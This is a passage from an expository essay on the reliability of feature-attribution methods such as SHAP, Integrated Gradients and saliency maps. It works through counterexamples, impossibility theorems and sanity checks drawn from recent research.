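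How much this matters in practice depends on how common strong suppressors are, and nobody has a general figure. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* calls their effect on real explanations "hard to estimate" and likely to differ between fields. *XAI-TRIS* provides some evidence from image benchmarks in which the researchers knew which pixels carried the signal. Explanations located those pixels less well when the background pixels correlated strongly with each other than when the background was pure random noise. The researchers attribute the difference to suppressors, since a model can use correlated background pixels to subtract noise from the signal. For any given application, the earlier paper recommends simulating realistic data from the same field, with known associations, and checking whether the scores recover them.

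## Shapley values that score the deciding feature at zero

A suppressor's score can mislead people about the data, but the model does depend on the suppressor. SHAP values can also mislead people about the model. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a two-feature model and an input for which the output cannot change unless the first feature changes. Yet the first feature's SHAP value is exactly zero, and the second's is positive. The scores are exact and the features are independent, so neither sampling error nor correlation can explain the result.

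### What Shapley's conditions prove

Shapley's rule starts from a value function $v$, which gives a number to every set of features, or coalition. It is the only rule that meets these conditions:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. For SHAP this is the output minus the average output, so efficiency is the same as completeness.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
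- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

The proof begins with very simple value functions. For a coalition $T$, let $u_T$ equal 1 for any coalition that contains all of $T$, and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ add nothing, so they get zero. Members of $T$ are interchangeable, so each gets $1/|T|$. Every value function is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of these simple ones, and only one set of weights $w_T$ works. Additivity then fixes every score:

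$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{w_T}{|T|}$$

The weight $w_T$ is what the features in $T$ add jointly, beyond what the smaller groups within $T$ add. The Shapley rule divides this weight equally among the features in $T$.

All of this concerns the value function $v$, and the conditions do not determine which $v$ to use. Sarpong and Commey note that Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi catalogued four different "Shapley values" for explaining models, each with its own value function. None of the conditions is about importance, either. They require a score of zero for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, but a feature that adds something to several coalitions can also score zero. Splitting joint winnings equally is a reasonable way to pay the members of a team, but a feature cannot be treated unfairly, so fairness is a weak reason to divide a joint effect equally.

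### The regression tree

The model is a regression tree whose two features each take the value 0 or 1. If $x_1=1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1=0$, the output is $-\tfrac12$ when $x_2=0$ and $\tfrac32$ when $x_2=1$. The case to explain is $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and the interventional and conditional value functions agree.

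| Known features | Inputs to average over | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | all four | $\tfrac34$ |
| $x_1$ | $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ | $1$ |
| $x_2$ | $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ | $\tfrac54$ |
| Both | $(1,1)$ | $1$ |

If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the value from $\tfrac34$ to 1, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it raises the value from $\tfrac34$ to $\tfrac54$, and $x_1$ then lowers it to 1. The scores are therefore

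$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac54\right)=0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14.$$

The Shapley values add up to $\tfrac14$, the gap between the output and the average. Yet the output stays at 1 as long as $x_1$ is 1, even if $x_2$ changes to 0. Changing $x_1$ to 0 raises the output to $\tfrac32$.

The zero follows from the weights in the uniqueness proof, which are $\tfrac14$ for $x_1$ alone, $\tfrac12$ for $x_2$ alone and $-\tfrac12$ for the pair. The rule splits the pair's weight equally, so $x_1$ receives $-\tfrac14$, which cancels its own $\tfrac14$.

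If the two outputs at $x_1=0$ are $a$ (for $x_2=0$) and $b$ (for $x_2=1$), then $\phi_1=(4-a-3b)/8$ and $\phi_2=(b-a)/8$, so $\phi_1$ is exactly zero only when $a+3b=4$. The ranking is wrong for a wider range of values. The score of $x_2$ is larger in absolute value than that of $x_1$ whenever $b$ is above 1 and the average of $a$ and $b$ is below 1, or $b$ is below 1 and the average is above 1.

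Similar results hold for other kinds of model. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves one for classifiers with more features, in which the effects of different coalitions on a deciding feature's score cancel in pairs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a continuous model in which the deciding feature scores zero, and a three-feature classification tree in which it scores zero and the other two features score about 0.08 and −0.5. The tree is weaker evidence because SHAP averages its class labels (0, 1, 4 and 7) as if they were quantities, so renumbering the classes would change the scores.

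No one knows how often this happens in trained models. Létoffé and colleagues ran the SHAP tool on every input of six small decision trees. In 43 of 112 cases, it ranked a feature that could not change the prediction above one that could. But they took the trees from an earlier paper on such failures, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary models.

### A logical test of relevance

The critics judge SHAP against a definition from logic. A set of features $X$ is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their present values $v_i$ guarantees the output, whatever the others do:

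$$\forall x:\ \big[x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big] \Rightarrow f(x)=f(v)$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. In the tree, $\{x_1\}$ is the only abductive explanation. The set $\{x_2\}$ is not sufficient, because $(0,1)$ has a different output, and $\{x_1,x_2\}$ remains sufficient without $x_2$. So $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not.

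Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, connect this definition to adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change a model's prediction. They prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose alteration changes the prediction. Relevance is thus a yes-or-no measure of the model's dependence on a feature at a particular input.

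Létoffé and colleagues correct the scores by keeping Shapley's rule and replacing the value function. A coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the tree, the empty set and $\{x_2\}$ are worth 0, while $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_1,x_2\}$ are worth 1. Feature $x_1$ adds 1 in both orders and $x_2$ adds nothing, so their scores are 1 and 0. In general, a corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. The corrected scores also work for classes without numerical values.

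This correction discards information about how far the output is from the average and whether a feature raised or lowered it, because the corrected scores always add up to 1. They can also be harder to compute. For some families of logical circuits, there are fast algorithms for ordinary SHAP values, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. The tool nuSHAP therefore approximates them, and for complex models it tests sufficiency only against a sample of inputs.

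In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets. They used a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. The average similarity was 0.84 for data on iris flowers, 0.37 for data on adults' incomes and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' results have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. The disagreement cannot show which ranking is better, because the two value functions measure different things.

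In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) found their earlier yes-or-no value function too coarse because it treats all insufficient sets alike, even if fixing one of them rules out many more adversarial examples than fixing another. They give a three-feature classifier in which any two features are sufficient, so each feature has a corrected score of $\tfrac13$. The case being explained has seven adversarial examples: one changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3. If a set's value is instead the number of these examples that fixing it rules out, the scores of features 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 6.

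*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) identifies a problem with averaging over orders. It considers a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome, with random noise of equal variance at each step. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add no information about the outcome. But with predictive accuracy as the value function, the Shapley values of the three features are $\tfrac26$, $\tfrac56$ and $\tfrac{11}{6}$, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ can improve predictions when they come before $X_3$. *MinShap* replaces the average with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1. In the regression tree, the smallest absolute change across the two orders is $\tfrac14$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so taking the minimum absolute change would also rank the tree's features correctly, without a new value function.

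### The reply that SHAP measures contribution

One reply to the critics is that SHAP values were never meant to identify which features can change an output. The chapter *Shapley Values* in Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning gives the usual reading, in which the scores divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, as Jack's do.

On this reading, the tree's scores explain why the output is $\tfrac14$ above average. To test this, we can compare $(1,1)$ with each of the four possible inputs, apply Shapley's rule to each comparison, and average the results.

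| Comparison input | Its output | Gap | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac32$ | $\tfrac12$ | $1$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $\tfrac32$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $0$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Average | $\tfrac34$ | $\tfrac14$ | $0$ | $\tfrac14$ |

Feature $x_1$ raised the output relative to $(0,0)$ and lowered it by the same amount relative to $(0,1)$. Its Shapley value of zero is correct as a net contribution, but it does not mean that $x_1$ had no influence. The score of $x_2$ also makes sense, because changing $x_2$ alone, starting from $(0,0)$, would raise the output by 2.

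The reply defends the scores but not a common interpretation of them. Létoffé and colleagues note that Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who proposed such scores before the SHAP tool existed, took a score of zero to mean that a feature contributes nothing to the prediction. An engineer who read the tree's scores that way would discard the only feature that can change the output. If SHAP values measured how much the model depends on each feature, altering the feature with the higher score would change the output more, but here altering it does not change the output at all.

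Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that the two measures simply differ, and answer that irrelevant features should have no importance and relevant ones should have some. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) adds that although every coalition is acceptable in game theory, some sets of features should not count in an explanation. In both arguments, importance means the power to change this output. Someone who asks why Jack's risk is above average means something else by importance, and the calculation for that question can legitimately include a coalition that leaves $x_1$ unknown.

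### True to the model or true to the data

The tree's features are independent, so the choice between interventional and conditional value functions did not matter. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have made opposite recommendations for correlated features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favoured the interventional choice for almost all uses, arguing that using the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured the conditional choice for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model at combinations of values that never occur in the data.

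Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue, as Watson later did, that the right choice depends on the question. Two of them, Lundberg and Lee, had introduced SHAP. They call conditional values "observational" and illustrate the difference with the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, where each feature is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, the observational scores are

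$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2+\tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3-\tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the last two are 2.4 and 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, both approach 2.5, although one coefficient is still 50% larger than the other.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI's interventional score was zero, but its observational score was not, because BMI correlates with features the model uses. Including BMI among the features being scored also reduced the observational scores of the others. Observational scores therefore depend partly on which unused features the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues say this could help detect bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive feature through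 its correlates, but they add that an ordinary correlation analysis could reveal the same thing.

A nonzero score for a feature the model doesn't use violates a condition that Sundararajan and Najmi call Dummy, which requires a score of zero if the model's output never varies with the feature. It doesn't violate Shapley's similar-sounding null-player condition, which concerns the value function rather than the model. Learning somebody's BMI changes the expected output even if the model doesn't use BMI, so BMI is not a null player.

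Chen and colleagues then tested each choice on a task that should suit it. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with their average values, one at a time, and recorded how quickly the predicted risk fell. Interventional scores did far better, but this result adds little because it follows from the algebra. The model's log odds are linear in the features, so a feature's interventional score equals the change in log odds that this replacement produces.

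In the other, more informative test, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones because they also gave credit to genes the Lasso had dropped. But interventional scores did about as well when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the observational scores took six hours. A biologist may therefore gain more from changing the model than from changing the value function. Neither change makes a score evidence of causation, and observational scores can still give credit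 to a suppressor.

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino measured how much correlation between features matters when analysts use ordinary tools. They simulated 50,000 cases with 50 features and a linear outcome, trained four kinds of model, and compared the rankings from SHAP and three other methods with the true coefficients. When the features were independent, the agreement was close to perfect. When they were correlated, with a median absolute correlation of only about 0.2, the typical rank correlation over 500 runs fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. These figures measure how well the scores describe the data, so a random forest that spreads its splits over correlated features would lower the agreement even if SHAP described the forest perfectly.

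### Several explanations for one prediction

These arguments all concern exact SHAP values, which usually require too much computation. With $d$ features, an exact score for one feature requires $2^{d-1}$ comparisons, each averaged over the data. Most tools therefore fill in missing values from a small sample of background cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how reliable the resulting scores are. They kept the model and the case fixed, drew a new background sample of 100 rows for each of five runs, and compared the runs in pairs.

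The least stable results came from a neural network for tabular data applied to a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, where the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs. Selecting more representative background rows reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs. The borrower data had only ten features, so the tool could evaluate every coalition. The choice of background rows is therefore the most likely source of the disagreement.

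The instability is easy to miss from the scores alone. Hwang and colleagues also measured the ordinary distance between two runs' lists of scores, and it almost never exceeded a benchmark based on random scores. When several features have nearly equal scores, small changes are enough to reorder them, so a user who reads only the ranking sees a new explanation even though the scores have barely changed. On the borrower data, several kinds of model had less stable rankings for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

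Making the scores more reliable does not necessarily make them valid. Replacing the background rows with cluster centres found by K-Means made the runs agree much more closely. But for a decision tree on the borrower data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly drawn rows. The cluster centres are a different baseline, so the scores were consistent but measured something different. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs. A larger background sample should also help but would take longer to run. With 100 rows, a single run over 9,000 of the borrowers already took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

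### Rankings of collinear features

On the smaller datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, and more precise SHAP values cannot remove that kind of variation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that it sets a limit on any ranking of collinear features, meaning features that are correlated with each other. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ across all of model $f$'s predictions, for example its average absolute SHAP value. No ranking can meet all of these requirements:

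- It is faithful, so it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable, so it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete in the sense that it leaves no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of scores.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose it holds for Jack's heart rate and blood protein, and a ranking without ties puts heart rate first. Stability requires heart rate to come first even for a model that scores the protein higher. But faithfulness to that model requires the protein to come first, so the ranking cannot be both stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language in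 which a computer checks each step.

The proof does little more than restate its assumption, so the theorem matters only where the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption from symmetry. They suppose that swapping the two features would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, that the training procedure has some randomness and does not inherently favor either feature, and that exact ties have probability zero (they describe their argument for this last point as informal). Each order then has probability $\tfrac12$, and two independently trained models disagree with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

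This derivation barely depends on correlation. Two independent features with equal effects would also swap ranks at random from one training sample to the next. Correlation makes the swings larger, because a model can rely almost entirely on either of two correlated features with little loss of accuracy. If one feature has a clearly stronger effect, it may rank first after every retraining despite the correlation, and then the theorem does not apply. The figure of one half also assumes that each retraining uses new data as well as a new random seed. If the data stay the same, chance patterns in them may make the same feature rank first each time.

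Estimates of the size of these swings depend on further assumptions, such as that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model splits on it. For boosted trees, each of which is trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it, Caraker and colleagues predict that the favoured feature in a correlated group will score $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as high as the others, or 5.26 times at a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. In their simulations, the ratio of split counts was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three, and they describe such predictions as correct only to an order of magnitude. Their survey of 77 public datasets is better evidence that the problem is common. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the datasets, and on one set of breast cancer data a pair of features changed places in 48% of comparisons, close to the theoretical maximum.

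The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their importance scores, and report a tie where the difference is too small to trust. The resulting ranking is stable, but it describes what the training procedure tends to produce. If a hospital installed one of the 25 models, and that model uses heart rate and ignores the protein, then reporting a tie between the two features is wrong for the model that diagnosed Jack.

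## Predicting a model's behaviour from Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Suppose Jack's hospital keeps one model and computes its scores exactly. His doctor sees +30 for heart rate and expects the predicted risk to fall if his heart slows. Checking whether she is right tests the score's criterion validity. If a score measures how the model depends on a feature, a user should be able to infer from it how the output will change when the feature does.

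Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that predicting a model's behaviour from feature-importance scores can be no better than random guessing when the scores satisfy completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP values do.

### Two models with the same score

Take a single feature $z$, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. One possible model is $f(z)=z$. Another rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1:

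$$g(z)=\begin{cases}4z & \text{if } z\le\tfrac12\\ 3-2z & \text{if } z>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 1 for both models. Integrated Gradients gets this score for $g$ by averaging a slope of 4 over the first half of the path with a slope of −2 over the second half. At the input, the slope is +1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, so a small increase in $z$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$.

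Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user must choose between two statements about the model near the input, for example $H_0$, that a small increase in the feature raises the output, and $H_1$, that it lowers the output. A test $h$ is any rule that takes the scores, and nothing else about the model, and returns a probability of choosing $H_1$. Its specificity is its chance of choosing correctly when $H_0$ is true, for whichever such model makes that chance lowest. Its sensitivity is the same thing for $H_1$:

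$$\text{spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in H_0}\big[1-h(\phi(f))\big],\qquad \text{sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in H_1}h(\phi(f))$$

In medicine these words usually refer to averages over patients, but here they refer to the worst case. Somebody who ignores the scores and chooses $H_1$ with probability $q$ has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no test based on complete and linear scores can beat this:

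$$\text{spec}(h)+\text{sens}(h)\le 1$$

Both models above, $f$ and $g$, have a score of 1, so any test based on the score chooses $H_1$ with the same probability $q$ for each. The test is therefore right about $g$ with probability $q$ and about $f$ with probability $1-q$. Knowing the outputs at the baseline and the input would not help, because the two models have the same outputs at both points.

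The general proof starts with two models that behave differently near the input. It then changes them only farther away, so that both have the same scores. This requires two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include the altered versions. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and neural networks can represent them. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses describe. If the baseline in the example were 0.99, the scores would be 0.01 for $f$ and −0.02 for $g$, and their signs would show whether each model rises or falls near the input.

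Linearity matters when there are several features, because completeness then fixes only the sum of their scores. If a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, linearity allows each function to be scored separately, so the argument for a single feature applies to each function.

### Recourse and spurious features

The theorem bears on two common uses of scores. One is recourse, which means telling a person what change would improve the model's decision about them. Models $f$ and $g$ both give a score of 1, but someone at $z=1$ who wants a higher output should raise $z$ under $f$ and lower it under $g$. The size of a score is no more reliable a guide than its sign. If a function rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and returns to 0 at $z=1$, the score is zero, but lowering $z$ slightly would still raise the output.

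Some decision systems use feature-importance scores to choose which changes to consider. *An integrated explainable AI framework with counterfactual optimization for decision support* describes a system that predicts which employees or customers will leave and searches for changes that would alter a prediction, giving priority to features with large absolute SHAP values. If such a search runs the model on each change it considers, it will not recommend one that leaves the prediction unaltered, but it can miss a change that would work. In the regression tree of the last section, the search would begin with $x_2$, which cannot change the output, and might never reach $x_1$, which can.

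The other use is finding spurious features, which a model should not rely on. Here the two hypotheses are that the output stays flat as the feature varies near the input, and that it does not. A nonzero score is the more useful result. If a model's output never varies with a feature, Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP both give that feature a score of zero, so a nonzero score means that the model depends on the feature somewhere, though perhaps not near this input. A score of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature, as the function that rises and returns to 0 shows. A developer who flags every nonzero score will therefore never flag a model that ignores the feature everywhere, but in the worst case will miss one that uses it. For the two hypotheses about behaviour near the input, this rule's worst-case sensitivity and specificity are both 0, because it also flags models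 whose output varies with the feature only farther away.

### How often the inference fails

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also tests the methods experimentally, because a rule that fails for $g$ might still work for most models that people use, which aren't trained to defeat a particular test. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with the networks' behaviour around 20 examples. For each method, they plotted the share of true cases detected against the share of false alarms as they varied the test's score threshold. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often stayed close to the diagonal of this plot, which is where random guessing lies.

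The researchers published these results as curves without summary numbers, and 20 examples is a small sample. The experiments are good evidence that the inference often fails for ordinary networks, but they do not give a failure rate that an engineer could apply to another model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for models drawn from a simple family of polynomials. The rate depends on the family. For example, suppose we draw quadratic functions $az+bz^2$ whose coefficients are independent and normal, with mean zero and equal variance. With the same baseline and input as before, the score is $a+b$ and the slope at the input is $a+2b$. Their signs differ only about 10% of the time.

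### Running the model instead

Jack's doctor could more simply change the heart rate in Jack's record and run the model again. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining exactly what the user wants to know, then evaluating the model at enough points to find out.

Suppose she wants to know whether any heart rate in a given range would bring the predicted risk below 50%. She can draw heart rates at random from the range and run the model on each. If the rates that work fill a tenth of the range, 30 draws will miss all of them only 4% of the time, since $0.9^{30}\approx 0.04$. The number of draws she needs grows quickly when several features change together. If three features can vary and the combinations that work span a tenth of each range, they fill only a thousandth of the space, and she needs about 3,000 draws for a similar chance of success.

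Bilodeau and colleagues give an example that takes about 20,000 evaluations, but they assume that the highest output is not at a corner of the permitted range. At a corner, much of the surrounding region lies outside the range, so fewer draws land near the peak. With three features, only an eighth of the region would remain inside the range, and the number of draws needed would rise from 3,000 to 24,000.

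Testing one or two features this way takes little computation compared with exact SHAP values, which also require many runs of the model. For a photograph with thousands of pixels, random draws could not adequately cover all possible changes, so the user would first have to decide which changes matter. The user also needs access to the model, which patients and loan applicants seldom have.

### What a user must know about the model

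The theorem does not apply to linear models because a straight line cannot change direction between the baseline and the input. Jack's model is linear and his heart rate is 30 beats above average, so his doctor can divide the heart-rate score of +30 by 30 and correctly conclude that each beat adds one point. But she has to know that the model is linear, which she cannot learn from the score.

Completeness was also designed to answer a different question, namely how much each feature contributes to the change in output between the baseline and the input. For both $f$ and $g$ that change is 1, so a score of 1 correctly measures the contribution of $z$. The score also correctly predicts that resetting $z$ to 0 lowers either output by 1. When several features interact, a feature's score may not predict the effect of resetting that feature alone. For the product $x_1x_2^2$ in the first section,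 Integrated Gradients gave scores of $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, but resetting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how much a user must already know about a model before an explanation can add anything. Their user knows which class of models the model belongs to and what it predicts for one case. An explanation may narrow the set of models that fit this knowledge. They call it informative if, for some random samples of other cases, the narrowed set can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the original set. This is a low standard, because ruling out a single pattern is enough.

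Interventional SHAP values do not meet this requirement for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can put any finite set of other cases into tiny leaves that avoid all those inputs, then make any predictions for them without changing the SHAP values. The same construction works if the user has explanations for a thousand cases instead of one. If the depth cannot exceed $K$, the tree has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it can isolate only a limited number of cases this way, and the SHAP values eventually become informative.

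Gradients follow the same pattern. The gradient at $z=1$ distinguishes $f$ from $g$, but if the model could be any differentiable function, the slope at one point implies nothing about the output even a short distance away. The slope is informative if it is bounded and can change only at a limited rate. Giving up completeness is therefore not enough to let a user predict the model's behaviour. This applies to newer methods such as *Prospector Heads* (2024), which deliberately satisfies neither completeness nor linearity, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), which rejects completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity.

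These negative results concern what a user can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can still help with debugging or exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For high-risk uses, they recommend giving people information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. Even with that information, an informative explanation might rule out too little to be useful.

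Engineers often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases and drop the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, shows that the average can be small even when the model depends on the feature, because SHAP values depend partly on the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. The practice becomes safe if engineers first shuffle each column of the data separately and average over the resulting cases. Shuffling may create impossible records, such as pregnant men, but this helps because the average then includes the combinations that could otherwise hide the model's dependence on the feature.

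The regression tree's features are already independent, so they need no shuffling. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero at $(1,1)$, but its average absolute value over the four inputs is $\tfrac14$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for $x_2$. An engineer who looked at the average would therefore not discard $x_1$. The average does not help Jack's doctor, who needs to know the direction of an effect for one patient.

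### Scores as idealisations

Scientists rely on false simplifications all the time, so perhaps a score can misdescribe a model and still help people understand it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses this defence against the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who had argued against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions because explanations of them must be wrong. Sullivan replies that falsehood alone is not a reason to reject an explanation. The ideal gas law assumes that particles do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the behaviour that the law describes. By contrast, a 2021 model from the Dutch health institute RIVM assumed that nitrogen spread only five kilometres from roads but much farther from farms. This simplified the computation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

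Sullivan considers the view that SHAP and LIME are like the gas law because they distort only what makes no difference to the decision. One way she proposes to check this is to see whether the simplified model gives the same outputs as the original. In a study she cites, the best method reached only about 85% agreement. Another is to remove every feature that the explanation marks as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. She knew of no experiment that tested this directly, but researchers had built models in which SHAP and LIME failed to reveal the most important feature. She concludes that both methods risk failing as idealisations of this kind.

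The regression tree, which gives the deciding feature a score of zero, supports her worry. But her standard also depends on what the explanation is for. Replacing $g$ with a straight line does no harm if the user only wants to compare the baseline with the input, but it is a serious distortion for someone at $z=1$ who wants to know which way to change $z$.

Sullivan also distinguishes understanding a decision from changing it. Someone who wants to change a decision needs to know how features affect each other in the world, but someone who only wants to understand the model does not. If race was the main reason for a decision, an accurate explanation would give the person nothing they could change, while useful advice about other features would hide the main reason. Sullivan accepts such advice as long as nobody presents it as an explanation.

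She suggests using several methods together, as chemists use incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and showing ordinary users all of them might be confusing, so she thinks the approach may suit only engineers who audit models. The choice of methods also matters. Adding SHAP values to Integrated Gradients would not help distinguish $f$ from $g$, because both methods give both models a score of 1. A gradient or a search for nearby inputs with different outputs would help, because both use the model's behaviour around the input.

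*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also defends approximate explanations, provided people acknowledge the approximation and test it empirically. If the claim is about how the model's output changes when Jack's heart slows, the test is to run the model at lower heart rates, which gives his doctor the answer whether or not she has the score.

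## Saliency maps of networks with random weights

People tend to judge saliency maps by eye, because nobody can try every possible change to a photograph. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the map seems right, even though it might highlight the bird for another reason, such as its sharp edges. A test of discriminant validity can check for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and drawing the map again. If the map stays the same, it depends on the picture or the network's architecture, not on anything the network learned.

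### The experiments of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) removed the learned relationship between images and labels in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and continuing until the whole network was random. Randomising single layers and leaving the rest intact gave similar results. Second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised the labels well enough to reach over 95% accuracy on the training images, but it could only guess on new ones. If a map of a CT scan looked the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

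Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, once using signed scores and once using absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

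Maps of the plain gradient changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Guided Backprop computes a gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero on the way, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM is the product of Guided Backprop and GradCAM.

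With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Shuffling the labels had much the same effect, changing the signs but leaving the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

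They also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially Guided Backprop's. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that edges catch people's attention, so a map of edges will seem reasonable whatever the network has learned.

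A small example shows how an untrained network can produce such a map. Take a row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, which continues in the same way at both ends. Each unit of the network adds its own pixel to the one on its left and subtracts the one on its right. It outputs the result if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the network's output is the sum over all units. Only the fourth unit is inactive, because $1+1-5=-3$. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights that connect it to active units, so the gradients are

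$$1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1.$$

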